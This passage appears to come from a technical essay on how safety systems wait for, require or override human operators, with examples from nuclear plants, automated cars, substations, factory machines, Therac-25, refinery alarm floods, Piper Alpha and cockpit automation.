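British guidance deals with this danger by treating starting and stopping a safety system differently. Operators must be able to start one early if they see the need, and to step in if it fails, but the design should not let them negate a correct safety action. ONR therefore expects that, during the 30-minute period, nobody can turn off or reduce a working safety system while a protection signal still requires it. At Three Mile Island, pressure in the reactor system stayed low, so such a design would probably have kept the water flowing.

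The principle applies only to correct safety actions. If a faulty sensor triggers the action, or if the action is harmful in an unusual accident, operators may be right to want to stop it. A design that prevents them from interfering is only as reliable as the signals that drive it, so the voting arrangements described in the previous section matter even more when a human can't overrule the result.

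### Why the US did not set a time limit

The NRC also considered a fixed rule for how much time operators should have for safety-related actions and when plants should automate those actions instead. It listed this as issue B-17 in 1978. According to the NRC's *Item B-17*, staff made an estimate in March 1982 that assumed trained operators would fail about once in 100 demands during the stressful early period and once in 1,000 later on. They assumed automatic safety controls would fail once in 10,000 demands.

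These rates were assumptions, and the estimate of benefits relied on several more. The staff put the total risk from US plants at 280,000 man-rem, a measure of radiation dose summed over a population. They attributed 40 percent of it to operator error and divided that share equally between the early and later periods, which gives 56,000 man-rem for each. They also assumed that operators took 10 percent of early actions and half of later ones, and that a new rule would automate half of the operators' early actions and a fifth of their later ones. They estimated that this would save 2,800 man-rem in the early period and 5,000 in the later one. The cost was $72 million, or about $9,200 per man-rem.

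The figure for the early period looks too low. It appears to be 56,000 multiplied by 10 percent and then by one half. If the 56,000 already counts only operators' errors, automating half of the operators' actions should remove nearly half of it, about ten times the staff's figure. The staff warned that a more detailed analysis could change the ratio of benefit to cost by a factor of 10 to 100 in either direction. They gave the issue a medium priority.

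In 2000 the NRC closed the issue without new requirements because it judged that other changes since 1978 had dealt with the concern. Plants had better operator training and simulators that matched their own control rooms, and each had studied its own accident risks. They had also adopted emergency procedures based on symptoms, which tell operators how to respond to readings such as a falling water level even if they don't know the cause. These changes reduce the time a person needs and the chance of a wrong diagnosis, whereas a 30-minute rule increases the time available. The record includes no measurement of how far the failure rate fell as a result.

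NRC's *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997) warned that a growing number of US nuclear plants were relying on operators in place of automatic equipment, often without properly considering human performance. It pointed them to an industry standard, ANSI/ANS-58.8, which gives estimates of reasonable response times. Plants could use other times if an analysis supported them. The standard also allows an operator to perform a safety action only if a single mistake in one step would not take the plant beyond its design limits.

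One of the cases in the notice was Salem Unit 2 in New Jersey. After a leak, the plant's emergency pumps drew water from a storage tank, and when the tank ran low, the crew had to switch them to another supply. The switch took more than ten manual actions. In 1996 the plant changed its procedure and assumed that operators would have 11.3 minutes to complete the switch after a small leak. The NRC found too little evidence for this assumption in the worst case, when one valve fails to close automatically. The plant's simulator could not reproduce that failure, so no crew had done a timed practice of it. The analysis had also left out plausible operator mistakes.

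Newer designs reduce the problem by needing less from operators. The Westinghouse AP1000, which runs in China and the US, cools its core using gravity and natural circulation, and its designers assume no operator action for 72 hours after the accidents it is built to withstand. US rules now have a category for plants that go further. Under *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities*, in the online code of US federal regulations (eCFR), a plant qualifies if it can meet its safety criteria without relying on any human action. Credible human errors must also be unable to disable its safety features, a condition close to the British principle.

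Plants that do not depend on their operators still have them, and the eCFR calls these operators "generally licensed". Another part of the eCFR requires plants that do depend on their operators to support their staffing plans with human factors analysis. In the US, a company may therefore rely on operators if it can show that they will cope, or it may design the plant not to depend on them.

### A two-minute timer that ends in action

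The automatic depressurization system in boiling-water reactors gives operators a short time to intervene and then acts by itself. It deals with a leak too small to reduce the pressure in the reactor vessel quickly. A high-pressure pump should replace the lost water. If it fails, the plant's other pumps can't push water into the vessel until the pressure falls. The system lowers the pressure by opening valves that release steam into a large pool of water.

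NRC's *Final Safety Evaluation by the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation*, a review of changes that the industry proposed in 2023, describes the logic in two common designs. The valves open only when all of these conditions are met:

1. Pressure is high in the drywell, the part of the containment around the reactor vessel. This suggests that a pipe has broken there. A break elsewhere may never produce the signal, so a separate bypass timer removes this condition after a set period.
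2. Water in the vessel has fallen to Level 1, low enough to threaten the cooling of the fuel.
3. A confirmatory signal shows that the water is also below Level 3, a higher mark. Water that has really fallen to Level 1 must have passed Level 3 on the way, so a Level 1 signal alone is probably false.
4. The initiation timer has run out.
5. At least one low-pressure pump is running, as shown by the pressure at its outlet. This is a permissive. Without it, the valves could release the reactor's steam when no pump was ready to replace the water.

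Rapid depressurization puts severe stress on the reactor vessel, so it should be avoided when the high-pressure pump is working. The timer gives the operator time to check whether it is. Before the timer runs out, the operator can restart it to gain more time or inhibit the system. If the operator does neither, the valves open.

The timer is typically set to 120 seconds, which is also the maximum, according to BWR Owners' Group's *Evaluation of NUREG-0737 Item II.K.3.18* (1982), a study by the utilities that owned these reactors. It resets automatically if the water rises back above Level 1. If the median operator needs one minute to judge whether the water is recovering, and σ is 0.5, about 8 percent will not have decided within two minutes. If the job required a full diagnosis with a median of ten minutes, almost nobody would finish in time. The system depends on the operator only to check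 one reading, and two minutes is enough for that.

The utilities did their study because, after Three Mile Island, the NRC wanted the system to work without manual help in more kinds of accident. Some accidents do not raise the drywell pressure directly, so operators had to open the valves by hand. The study estimated that operators had at least 30 to 40 minutes in the worst case. The utilities considered the existing design adequate because these accidents develop slowly and crews had new procedures for them. They also examined seven ways to change the design. One was to add a bypass timer of about 8 minutes. After the usual 2-minute delay that followed, the valves would open 10 minutes after the water reached Level 1. The utilities' calculations showed that the core would still get enough cooling.

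Four of the seven options included a switch to inhibit the system. At the time, operators could hold off depressurization only by pressing a reset button at least once every two minutes. This was a serious burden if the control rods failed to stop the reactor and operators had to inject boron, which absorbs neutrons and shuts down the chain reaction. If the vessel lost pressure at that point, the low-pressure pumps could flood it with plain water and dilute the boron. The BWR Owners' Group called repeated resetting "cumbersome at best" because it would take up much of one operator's time. Operators could instead lock out all the low-pressure pumps, but they might need some of them to cool the pool.

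A rough calculation supports the utilities' argument. Holding the system off for half an hour takes about 15 resets. If a busy operator independently has a 1 percent chance of missing each reset, the probability of missing at least one is 14 percent. A switch replaces the resets with a single action. The study concluded that the switch would barely affect the reliability of depressurization, since operators could already prevent depressurization with resets. The NRC now describes a bypass timer and permanent inhibition as features of typical plants, which suggests that the industry widely adopted both.

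The switch is hard to reconcile with the British principle because it lets a crew that has misread the situation block a correct safety action, much as the crew at Three Mile Island did. The timer alone fits the 30-minute rule well, because in most accidents the operator can safely do nothing. The US design includes the switch because depressurization is the wrong response in some accidents, and the automatic logic can't detect all of them. Logic that inhibited depressurization only after detecting that boron injection had begun would reduce the conflict, but it would need more sensors and have more ways to fail.

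### Act, cancel or go to a safe state

If nobody answers before the depressurization timer runs out, the system acts. Some aircraft also recover automatically from a dangerous flight path if the pilot does not respond. A designer can instead have the system cancel the action, as electrical controls do when they drop a selected command after a timeout, or move to a safe state.

If nobody answers, the system can act, cancel, or go to a safe state, and the best default is the one with the lowest expected harm. Let *q* be the probability that the action is needed, given that no answer has come. Let *A* be the harm from taking the action when it is not needed, *C* the harm from omitting it when it is needed, and *S* the harm from going to a safe state. The expected harm is (1 − *q*)*A* if the system acts, *qC* if it cancels, and *S* if it goes to the safe state.

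Suppose a reactor has only a 20 percent chance of needing depressurization, but failing to do it when needed is 100 times as harmful as doing it unnecessarily. If the harm of wrongly acting (*A*) is 1 and the harm of wrongly canceling (*C*) is 100, acting has an expected harm of 0.8 and canceling has one of 20, so the system should act if nobody answers. A remote command to switch on a power line may be 90 percent likely to be right, but a mistake could kill someone working on the line, while a delay would only be inconvenient. If *A* is 1,000 and *C* is 1, acting has an expected harm of 100 and canceling 0.9, so the command should lapse.

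| Default | Example | What can go wrong when nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| Act | Reactor depressurization | The system takes a harmful action that an alert operator would have stopped |
| Cancel | Electrical command that times out | A necessary action does not happen |
| Safe state | Car that stops itself | The stop is itself risky, or the safe state is out of reach |

If an alert operator studies a request and chooses not to object, the action is more likely to be right. If the operator is asleep or in another room, their silence is not evidence about whether the action is right. The system usually can't distinguish these cases, so a designer should choose a default that is acceptable when nobody has looked at the request.

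### Handing a car back to its driver

Automated lane keeping is an example of defaulting to a safe state. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that steer a car and control its speed on roads that bar pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between the two directions of traffic. These systems are in charge of the driving, unlike the driver-assistance systems under Regulation No. 171, which the driver must supervise. The original version limited them to 60 km/h, but amendments in force since January 2023 allow up to 130 km/h.

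When the system can't continue, it issues a "transition demand", a request for the driver to take over. If the reason is known in advance, such as a motorway exit, it must issue the demand early enough for the car to stop before that point. For an unexpected event, such as roadworks or bad weather, it must issue the demand as soon as it detects the problem. While it waits, it keeps driving and may slow down, but normally it may not stop. It must make the warning more insistent within 4 seconds. If the driver still has not taken over, it begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", which brings the car to a halt with its hazard lights on. The manoeuvre may not start until 10 seconds after the request, except after a severe failure, when it may start at once.

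At 130 km/h a car travels about 360 meters in those 10 seconds. The system should normally brake at no more than 4 meters per second squared, so stopping takes another 9 seconds and 160 meters. If the driver never responds, the car may therefore travel at least 520 meters after the request, unless it slows down earlier. At 60 km/h the same sequence takes about 200 meters. The higher speed limit more than doubled the distance over which the automation has to keep working after the request.

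The system also checks in advance that the driver is available to respond. It must make a transition demand if the driver has been out of the seat for more than a second or has unfastened the seat belt. It treats the driver as unavailable unless at least two signs, such as blinking or deliberate head movement, have confirmed availability within the last 30 seconds. If the driver is unavailable by this test, the system must immediately give a warning, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it must make a transition demand. The system does not make a transition demand before emergency braking, because a driver could not respond in time to prevent a collision.

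Whether 10 seconds is enough depends on what counts as taking over. The 2025 review *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* defines takeover time as the interval between the request and the driver's first conscious input. Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 studies in 2019 and found an average of about 2.7 seconds, but the averages in individual studies ranged from under 1 second to almost 20. These figures mix urgent and relaxed takeovers, so they don't describe a single distribution. If takeover times were, for example, lognormal with a median of 4 seconds and σ = 0.5, about 3 percent of drivers would not have responded after 10 seconds. With thousands of requests a day, unanswered ones would be routine, and the automatic stop would have to work well every time.

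*Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* (2026), a study of combined smell and sound alerts, describes takeover time as "informative but incomplete" because a driver may touch the controls quickly and still steer poorly. The driver has to notice the request, look at the road, work out what is happening, choose an action and then steady the car. Under Regulation No. 157, once a request is under way, taking hold of the wheel switches the system off only if the system also confirms that the driver is attentive. This covers part of the problem, but it is harder to detect whether the driver understands the situation.

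Some researchers would replace the fixed wait with one that varies. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) describes a simulator experiment in which drivers travelling at 100 km/h were each asked to take control nine times while doing a memory task. The researchers varied the task's difficulty and the traffic density, and asked drivers how many more or fewer seconds they would have liked. A car that could estimate these needs might request a takeover earlier when the driver is busy. If a problem arises suddenly, the car can't request a takeover before detecting it, so it can only give the driver more time by slowing down or driving itself for longer.

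The waiting times in Regulation No. 157 appear unchanged since 2023. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), a running list of amendments, summarizes four later supplements, none of which mentions waiting times. It also reports plans for a March 2027 vote on another supplement, about using the system across different territories.

A broader regulation may soon take over part of Regulation No. 157's role. In June, UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that a UN forum had adopted rules for fully automated driving and expected them to take effect in about a month. However, in a treaty notice dated July 30, the United Nations (2026) gave governments six months to object to the draft, known as Regulation 185. It will take effect after that unless more than a fifth of them object. A related amendment, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement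 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026), would exempt lane-keeping systems approved under the new regulation from Regulation No. 157.

The new rules rely less on fixed pass-or-fail tests and more on the manufacturer's safety case and on monitoring cars in use, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). Manufacturers may therefore have to use their own evidence to justify how long their cars wait for a driver to respond, much as US nuclear plants must justify the time they allow their operators.

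## Selecting, arming and resetting in industrial controls

Industrial equipment often requires two separate actions from a person before it does anything dangerous. An operator selects a circuit breaker and then operates it, or resets a press and then starts it. The equipment is on hold between the two actions, and it normally stays as it is if the second action never comes.

### Select-before-operate

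An operator may switch a substation's circuit breakers from a control room in another city. IEC 61850, an international standard for communication between substation equipment, includes a method called direct control, in which the operator's computer sends a command and the device carries it out. According to WinCC OA's *IEC 61850 Control Model*, the documentation for a control-room software package, direct control can't prevent conflicts when several computers send commands at the same time.

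The alternative is select-before-operate, which divides the command into steps:

1. Select: the operator's computer names one device and asks to control it. In one version, it also sends the intended position, such as "open".
2. Reserve: if the device is free, it accepts the request and refuses commands from every other computer. The controller may also reserve neighboring equipment whose position affects whether the switching is safe.
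3. Check: the controller tests the interlocks, for example that nobody has grounded the line.
4. Operate: the same computer sends the command within a time limit, and the controller checks the conditions again before it moves the breaker.
5. Cancel or time out: if the operator cancels or the time runs out, the device drops the selection and becomes available to others.
6. Report: in the version with "enhanced security", the device reports when it has finished or why it failed.

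Suppose a reservation lasts 30 seconds. Operator A selects breaker 12 at 10:00:00. Operator B tries to select it ten seconds later, and the device rejects the request. A then takes a phone call and sends the operate command at 10:00:40, after the reservation has lapsed. *Line distance protection REL650 2.2 IEC* describes an ABB relay that responds to a late command with "Object-not-selected". A has to start again, so the controller repeats its checks on the equipment's current state.

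The same relay has separate timers for the operator's delay, the reservation of neighboring equipment, and the movement of the breaker, so an engineer can tell from the log whether the operator was slow, a neighboring circuit did not respond, or the breaker stuck.

The completion report matters because a device can reach its new position before it is ready for another command. NettedAutomation's *What is “Control with Enhanced Security”?* (2015) gives the example of a spring-driven breaker, which opens at once but then needs time to recharge its spring. The device sends the completion report only when the spring is ready, and nobody can start a new command before then. Schneider Electric's *Controls with Enhanced Security* also requires every command sequence to end with a completion message, and it allows only the computer that made the selection to move the device from one state to another.

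This protocol is good at catching slips. An operator who means to click breaker 12 but clicks 21 sees 21 marked as selected and has a chance to cancel. It also catches stray messages and collisions between two operators, because a single message can't move the breaker and all the messages in one sequence must carry the same sender and sequence number.

Requiring operators to select a device before operating it does not catch a wrong intention. If the operator's instructions list breaker 21 by mistake, the operator selects 21, sees 21 on the screen and operates it. Suppose slips and wrong instructions each occur once in 1,000 commands, and operators notice nine out of ten slips at the second step. The total error rate falls only from 2 to 1.1 per 1,000, and nearly all the remaining errors are wrong instructions. The protocol also does not guarantee that a person pauses between the steps. IEC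 61850 has separate codes for commands from operators and from automatic programs, and a program can send both steps within a fraction of a second.

Interlocks catch wrong intentions that would be electrically dangerous, such as closing a breaker onto a line that a maintenance crew has connected to the ground. *Advancement of Safety Features for Industrial Power System Operations and Control* (Pandya, Pandya and colleagues, 2024) describes the interlocks at a large oil and gas site. A breaker there closes only if the switches around it are in confirmed positions, no trip is active and the voltages are acceptable. A relay at one end of a line can sense that the line has no voltage, but it can't tell whether someone has grounded the far end, so the relays at the two ends exchange signals. If the main relay is out of service, an operator can still open the breaker from a local panel, but the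 site's procedure forbids closing it.

No interlock can detect that an operator is about to disconnect the wrong customer, because the disconnection may meet every electrical condition.

Another setting determines who may give commands. Corna and Oliveira (2025), in *Benefits of Implementing Control Authority in Substation Automation Systems*, tested a relay set to accept commands only from the panel beside it. It blocked commands from the substation's control room and from the remote control center, and recorded each refusal. A worker at the breaker can also turn a key that blocks all electronic commands, which gives the final say to the person an unexpected command would be most likely to hurt.

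### Guards, two-hand controls and resets

Several devices on factory machines also hold an action until a condition is met. An ordinary interlocked guard stops the machine when someone opens the guard. This is enough if the machine stops before the person can reach the danger, but a large saw blade may spin for ten seconds after the power goes off, and a hand can reach it in less than one. With guard locking, a worker asks to open the door, and it stays shut until a measurement shows that the blade has stopped or a timer runs out, without a second person having to approve the request. Locks on guards that people can walk through need a release on the inside, since someone may be shut in.

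A two-hand control makes the operator of a press use two buttons, far enough apart to need both hands. In the strictest designs, the operator must push both buttons within half a second of each other and hold them down while the press closes. Releasing either button stops the press. The operator must also release both before the next stroke, so the press can't be run repeatedly with one button tied down.

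The buttons on a two-hand control have to be far enough from the press that the operator can't reach into it before it stops. The usual calculation multiplies the stopping time by a hand speed of 1.6 meters per second and adds 250 millimeters. For a press that stops in 0.2 seconds, the minimum distance is 570 millimeters. If the brake wears and the stopping time rises to 0.3 seconds, the distance should be 730 millimeters, so buttons that were safe when the press was new may now be too close. The control also doesn't protect a helper standing beside the press, whose hands are both free.

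After a trip, a machine should not restart merely because the cause has gone away. If a worker walks into a robot cell and the door swings shut, the door's interlock is satisfied while the worker is still inside. Designers therefore require a manual reset. The reset button should be outside the danger area, where the person pressing it can see that nobody is inside. It should work only when all the safeguards are back in place, and pressing it should only allow a separate start command, not start the machine. Process plants often do the same with valves, which stay closed after a shutdown until an operator resets them.

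A reset button works even if the person pressing it has not checked the area. Some large robot cells therefore have a second button inside, which the worker must press on the way out, so that at least one person has walked through the area.

Sometimes people need to work with a safeguard out of action. A technician who teaches a robot its path may have to stand inside the fence. A keyed switch takes the robot out of automatic operation and limits its speed, typically to 250 millimeters per second. The technician also holds a three-position switch that allows movement only in the middle position, so the robot stops if the technician lets go or clenches the switch in fright. On a process plant, someone may need to test a sensor without shutting down the unit. Good practice is for a named person to authorize the bypass for a limited time, with a visible indication that it is on and a substitute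 precaution, such as a worker watching a gauge.

A bypass is riskier than releasing a single action because everything that happens is unprotected until someone restores the protection. Operators can similarly shelve an alarm, which silences it for a set period. *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024), by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board, describes how an operator in Ohio, facing a stream of alarms, shelved both of a tower's high-level alarms as it filled with naphtha, a flammable liquid. The refinery allowed operators to shelve some alarms for up to 12 hours.

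### Therac-25

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, often paused for no clear reason, and its operators could resume treatment by pressing one key. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave six people massive overdoses. Leveson's *Medical Devices* gives a detailed account.

The machine could treat patients with electrons or with X-rays. To make X-rays, it aimed an electron beam about 100 times as strong as the one used for electron treatment at a metal target. A filter then evened out the X-rays and absorbed much of them. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each type of treatment. If the machine produced the strong beam with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient would receive an enormous dose.

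An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this. The manufacturer, AECL, relied more on software in the Therac-25 and did not duplicate all of that hardware. Related software faults later turned up in the Therac-20, but they had injured nobody because the hardware interlocks stopped the beam.

AECL had also weakened a confirmation step. Operators set up part of the treatment by hand in the treatment room and then typed the same data at the console, and the machine allowed treatment only if the two matched. When operators complained that this took too long, AECL changed the software so that they could copy the data by pressing the return key. The screen still displayed "VERIFIED", but the comparison was no longer a check on the copied values.

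When the machine detected a fault, it stopped in one of two ways. After a "treatment suspend", the operator had to reset the whole machine. After a "treatment pause", the operator only had to press "P" to proceed, and could do so up to five times before the machine required a reset. Many faults appeared only as the word "MALFUNCTION" and a number from 1 to 64, which the operator's manual did not explain. One therapist reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. Almost all were harmless, and an operator involved in one accident testified to having become insensitive to them, much as people become used to approval prompts in software.

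On March 21, 1986, at a cancer center in Tyler, Texas, an operator typed "x" for X-rays by mistake, changed it to "e" for electrons, and pressed return through the remaining fields. The screen showed the settings as verified and the beam as ready. But the software had missed part of the quick correction, so the turntable moved to the electron position while the beam kept its X-ray setting.

The operator started the treatment. The machine stopped almost at once and displayed "MALFUNCTION 54", a treatment pause and a reading of 6 dose units out of the 202 requested. The operator pressed "P" to proceed. The patient, who had felt something like an electric shock, was getting up to find help when the second burst struck. The operator could not see or hear this, because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. Later simulations suggested a dose of 16,500 to 25,000 rads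 in a small area, compared with the 180 the doctor had prescribed. The patient died five months later.

The hold came too late to prevent the first burst, which only a check on the beam and turntable could have stopped. It might have prevented the second, but the display indicated that the dose was too low, so pressing "P" was a reasonable response. An AECL technician later testified that malfunction 54 meant the dose was either too high or too low. The detectors that measured the dose could saturate under a very strong beam, and the software did not warn the operator when this happened.

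The limit of five presses also gave little protection, because it was the same whatever had gone wrong. The engineering magazine Create Digital describes how the same key was used during an earlier overdose in Ontario, in which the patient received 13,000 to 17,000 rads.

After the accidents, AECL added hardware safeguards and required operators to re-enter the treatment settings after any dose-related interruption. *The Therac-25* (Leveson, 2017) recommends making it easy to reach a safe state and hard to do anything that could lead to an unsafe one, whereas the "P" key did the opposite. It also reports that some newer safety-critical systems let operators turn off alarms without any on-screen indication that they are off.

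### Counting an operator as a layer of protection

In its safety analysis, AECL put the chance that the computer would select the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, without justifying the figure. Analysts in the chemical and oil industries are much more cautious about human reliability. In layer-of-protection analysis, they estimate how often something goes wrong and multiply by the probability that each safeguard fails. According to The Petro Solutions' *Alarms with Operator Response as an Independent Protection Layer*, they can assume that an alarm with an operator's response fails one time in ten if the alarm is independent of the original fault. Analysts rarely claim a lower failure rate.

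Teaching slides from Purdue University list the usual conditions:

- An alarm must sound, because a reading on a screen is not enough.
- Someone must always be present where it sounds.
- Operators must have a procedure for the alarm and training in it.
- They must have about 20 minutes before the situation becomes dangerous.

An analyst may not count the operator twice in the same scenario or count training as a separate safeguard. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)* adds that the safeguard must be specific to the hazard and auditable.

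Giving an operator 20 minutes to respond does not always justify the 10 percent figure. Under the response-time formula in the previous section, with σ at 0.8, about 4 percent of operators would fail to respond within 20 minutes if the median response took 5 minutes, and about 19 percent if it took 10. Process Improvement Institute (2011), a consultancy, also points out that operators almost always have other tasks under way when an alarm sounds, and that nobody can predict what state the rest of the plant will be in.

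An example in Process Improvement Institute (2026) shows how the test of independence works. A plant draws liquid from a set of storage spheres, and operators must switch to another sphere when one runs low. The analysts did not credit the ordinary level gauge and its alarm, because failure to act on that gauge was part of the original problem. They were willing to credit an alarm from a separate safety transmitter, which left operators more than 60 minutes to switch. But they called it only a possible safeguard and recommended writing the operators' response into a troubleshooting guide.

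Aqua Energy Expo's *Basic Introduction to SIL Assessment using Layers of Protection Analysis LOPA* (2023) gives figures for an example plant that loses its cooling water four times a year, which can lead to a release of flammable material and a fire.

| What has to happen | Probability | Resulting frequency per year |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling water fails | | 4 |
| The process design can't cope with the loss | 0.004 | 0.016 |
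| The operator fails to respond | 0.15 | 0.0024 |
| The relief valve fails | 0.1 | 0.00024 |
| The release ignites | 0.3 | 0.000072 |

The result is one fire in about 14,000 years. If the company's limit is one in 100,000 years, it needs to reduce the risk by a further factor of 7.2. An automatic shutdown that failed one time in ten would be enough.

The estimated fire frequency depends heavily on how much credit the operator is given. If the alarm uses the same sensor that caused the problem, the operator gets no credit, and the estimate becomes one fire in about 2,100 years. If an analyst wrongly counts the operator twice, once for each of two alarms, it becomes one in about 93,000 years. The plant would then appear almost safe enough without any new equipment, although the same person would have to answer both alarms. Sensor voting can make an alarm more dependable, but it doesn't make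 that person's two responses independent.

Independence can also fail because a loss of cooling water affects many parts of a plant at once, so this alarm would probably arrive with dozens of others. If the operator had a 50 percent chance of failing in those conditions, the estimate would be one fire in about 4,200 years.

Leveson objects to the whole approach. In Leveson's experience of accident investigations, an earlier risk assessment had always persuaded people that the accident could not happen. These assessments tend to leave out whatever is hard to measure, such as mistakes in software requirements. As an alternative, Leveson proposes the US Navy's submarine safety program, which bases decisions on verifiable evidence and does not accept probabilities of future events. The navy lost about one submarine every three years before the program began in 1963. As of 2017, it had lost no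 submarines in the program.

A case from the Toledo refinery supports part of this objection. While designing a new unit there in 2016, engineers may have removed an interlock that would have closed the naphtha valve when the tower became too full. According to a project note, the company's generic analysis required only a relief valve for this scenario. The relief valve protected the tower against excess pressure, and the arithmetic may have been correct for that hazard. But the valve could not stop liquid from overflowing through another pipe, which the team had not considered.

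Still, one in ten is a modest claim, and the method makes a team ask whether an alarm is independent and whether anyone has time to answer it. It seems most useful for showing that a plant relies too heavily on its operators and least useful for proving that a particular accident will almost never happen.

### When alarms arrive faster than people can answer them

On July 24, 1994, an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, injured 26 people. A lightning storm had upset the plant that morning, and operators spent about five hours trying to keep it going. One valve was shut although the control system showed it as open, so liquid built up behind it and eventually reached the flare system, where a pipe broke. In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, the two operators received 275 alarms. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's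 Health and Safety Executive, also lists as causes screens that gave no overview of the process and the attempt to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down.

CSB's report on Toledo collects the guidance that industry bodies now give on alarm rates.

| Alarms in 10 minutes | Guidance |
|---|---|
| More than 10 | An alarm flood, by the common definition |
| 20 to 100 after an upset | Hard to cope with, according to EEMUA, an association of equipment users |
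| More than 50 at the peak | The plant should assess the effect on operators, according to the ASM Consortium, an industry research group |
| More than 100 after an upset | Excessive, and likely to make operators give up on the alarm system, according to EEMUA |

The alarm rate at Milford Haven was about 250 alarms in 10 minutes. Almost three decades later, on September 20, 2022, one operator's console at the Toledo refinery recorded as many as 281 in 10 minutes, and 3,712 in 12 hours. That evening naphtha overflowed from the tower into a drum that supplied fuel gas to the refinery's furnaces. The drum's high-level alarm sounded at 6:10 p.m. It was color-coded as high priority, and the refinery's safety analysis had assumed that operators would respond to alarms like it. The control room did not radio the workers outside until 6:17, after another 55 alarms had sounded. The workers tried to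 drain the drum by hand, and naphtha reached the ground. The vapor ignited at 6:46 and killed two brothers, Ben and Max Morrissey.

The most frequent alarm that evening, for high flow into the drum, pointed toward the source of the liquid and sounded 22 times in one minute. CSB found no evidence that anyone in the control room acted on it, and the valve feeding the tower stayed open until 7:04.

CSB concludes that better alarm design would have made the alarm flood more manageable. A short delay before an alarm sounds, or a margin around its limit, can stop the same alarm from repeating when a reading hovers near the limit. In the 75 minutes before the fire, the console received 765 alarms, an average of 102 every 10 minutes, and six alarms accounted for 47 percent of them. Without those six, the average would still have been about 54, which suggests that these changes would not have been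 enough. CSB also thinks that shutting down the unit would have helped. A shutdown would have addressed the cause of the alarms.

Long-term averages can hide floods like this. ISA 18.2, the main standard on alarm systems, recommends that a system be in flood less than about 1 percent of the time, measured over at least 30 days. One percent of 30 days is 7.2 hours, which could all fall on one person's shift. The console averaged 9.5 alarms an hour the day before the fire and 254.5 an hour on the day of the fire.

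CSB asked the International Society of Automation, which publishes the standard, to add targets for individual alarm floods. According to CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2025), the society intended to do so, but the recommendation was still open in May 2025. CSB reports that the refinery's new owner now reviews alarm floods daily as well as monthly and tracks each console that exceeds a set number of alarms in 10 minutes.

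### Asking for permission to stop

Escalation takes time even when the person who notices the danger is right. On July 6, 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform. The disaster killed 167 men, according to the energy secretary's statement to Parliament (Hansard, 1990). Piper Alpha sent its oil to the island of Flotta through a 128-mile undersea pipeline (Loss Prevention Bulletin), and two other platforms, Claymore and Tartan, fed the same line. While those two platforms kept pumping, the pressure in the line could drive oil back toward the fire.

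Claymore and Tartan were slow to stop production. The usual explanation is that their managers were reluctant to act without word from Piper Alpha or approval from the company onshore. Part of the delay also came from the first explosions, which cut communications between the platforms, according to the engineering blog moonmetrix, so the people on Claymore and Tartan could not easily find out how bad the fire was. The blog's author thinks that closing the oil lines sooner would probably have made a difference. Releasing the gas from the pipelines between the platforms would almost certainly not have averted the disaster, because it would have taken too long. Faster permission might therefore have reduced the fire, but it probably could not have saved the platform.

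The linked platforms kept pumping by default until someone decided otherwise, and the explosion that made stopping urgent also cut off one of the people their staff needed to ask. A rule to stop pumping whenever contact was lost would have avoided this but caused some unnecessary shutdowns. If one lost connection in 50 meant a real emergency, the rule would be worthwhile as long as failing to stop in an emergency did more than 49 times the harm of an unnecessary shutdown.

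The Toledo refinery had a similar problem on the morning of the fire. A relief valve was opening and closing so rapidly that it shook the pipe attached to it. An operator beside it radioed for permission to isolate the valve, saying, "I really need somebody to ok me to block that PSV in." About 25 minutes later, a small pipe connection broke off and naphtha escaped, which began the chain of upsets that led to the fire that evening.

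Holding that request was reasonable because isolating a relief valve removes a protection against excess pressure. By contrast, some of the refinery's procedures already gave qualified operators full authority to shut down the unit when conditions were unsafe, but the emergency shutdown came too late to prevent the leak. CSB recommended clearer authority to stop work and regular training in using it, especially during alarm floods. It regards this authority as a last resort, because one employee may have to contradict a group in the middle of an emergency, and it also asked the refinery to install automatic overfill controls that do not rely solely on people.

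## Asking pilots to consent before the automation acts

Airline pilots often use a two-step command much like a substation's select-before-operate. A pilot prepares a change to the flight path, the automation displays it, and the change takes effect only when the pilot confirms it. Until then, the airliner keeps flying its old path, which may no longer be safe.

### Three holds in the cockpit

Most airliners follow a route stored in a flight management system (FMS), a computer that navigates and can steer the airplane through the autopilot. To change the route, a pilot types in a new waypoint, a named position. The FMS calculates the new route but leaves it pending until the pilot executes or erases it. Aeronautica Civil's *Cali Accident Report* (1996), a Colombian investigation of a Boeing 757 crash, describes simulator tests of this step. The pending route appeared on the map as a dashed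 white line. When someone pressed the execute button, the line became solid magenta and the airplane turned to follow it. The FMS responded within about two seconds.

With datalink, the hold begins when an air traffic controller sends an instruction as a digital message instead of speaking it over the radio. The pilot can accept it, reject it, or reply "standby" to ask for more time. During a standby, the instruction stays open and the earlier instructions remain in effect. Some aircraft also let the pilot load the new instruction into the flight management system (FMS) by pressing a button, which avoids typing errors.

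Accepting an instruction and executing it are separate steps. By accepting, the pilot promises the controller that the crew will comply, but the airplane changes course only when the pilot executes the instruction. A pilot can therefore accept a sound instruction and carry it out wrongly, for example by overlooking the time in "at 12:00, climb to 37,000 feet" and climbing at once.

Before pilots shut down an engine in flight, their procedures typically require one pilot to touch the lever, name the engine, and wait for the other to confirm before moving it. The controls don't enforce this hold. The crew may be able to restart an engine they shut down by mistake, but a restart takes time, and an airplane without power loses height.

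### What pilots prefer

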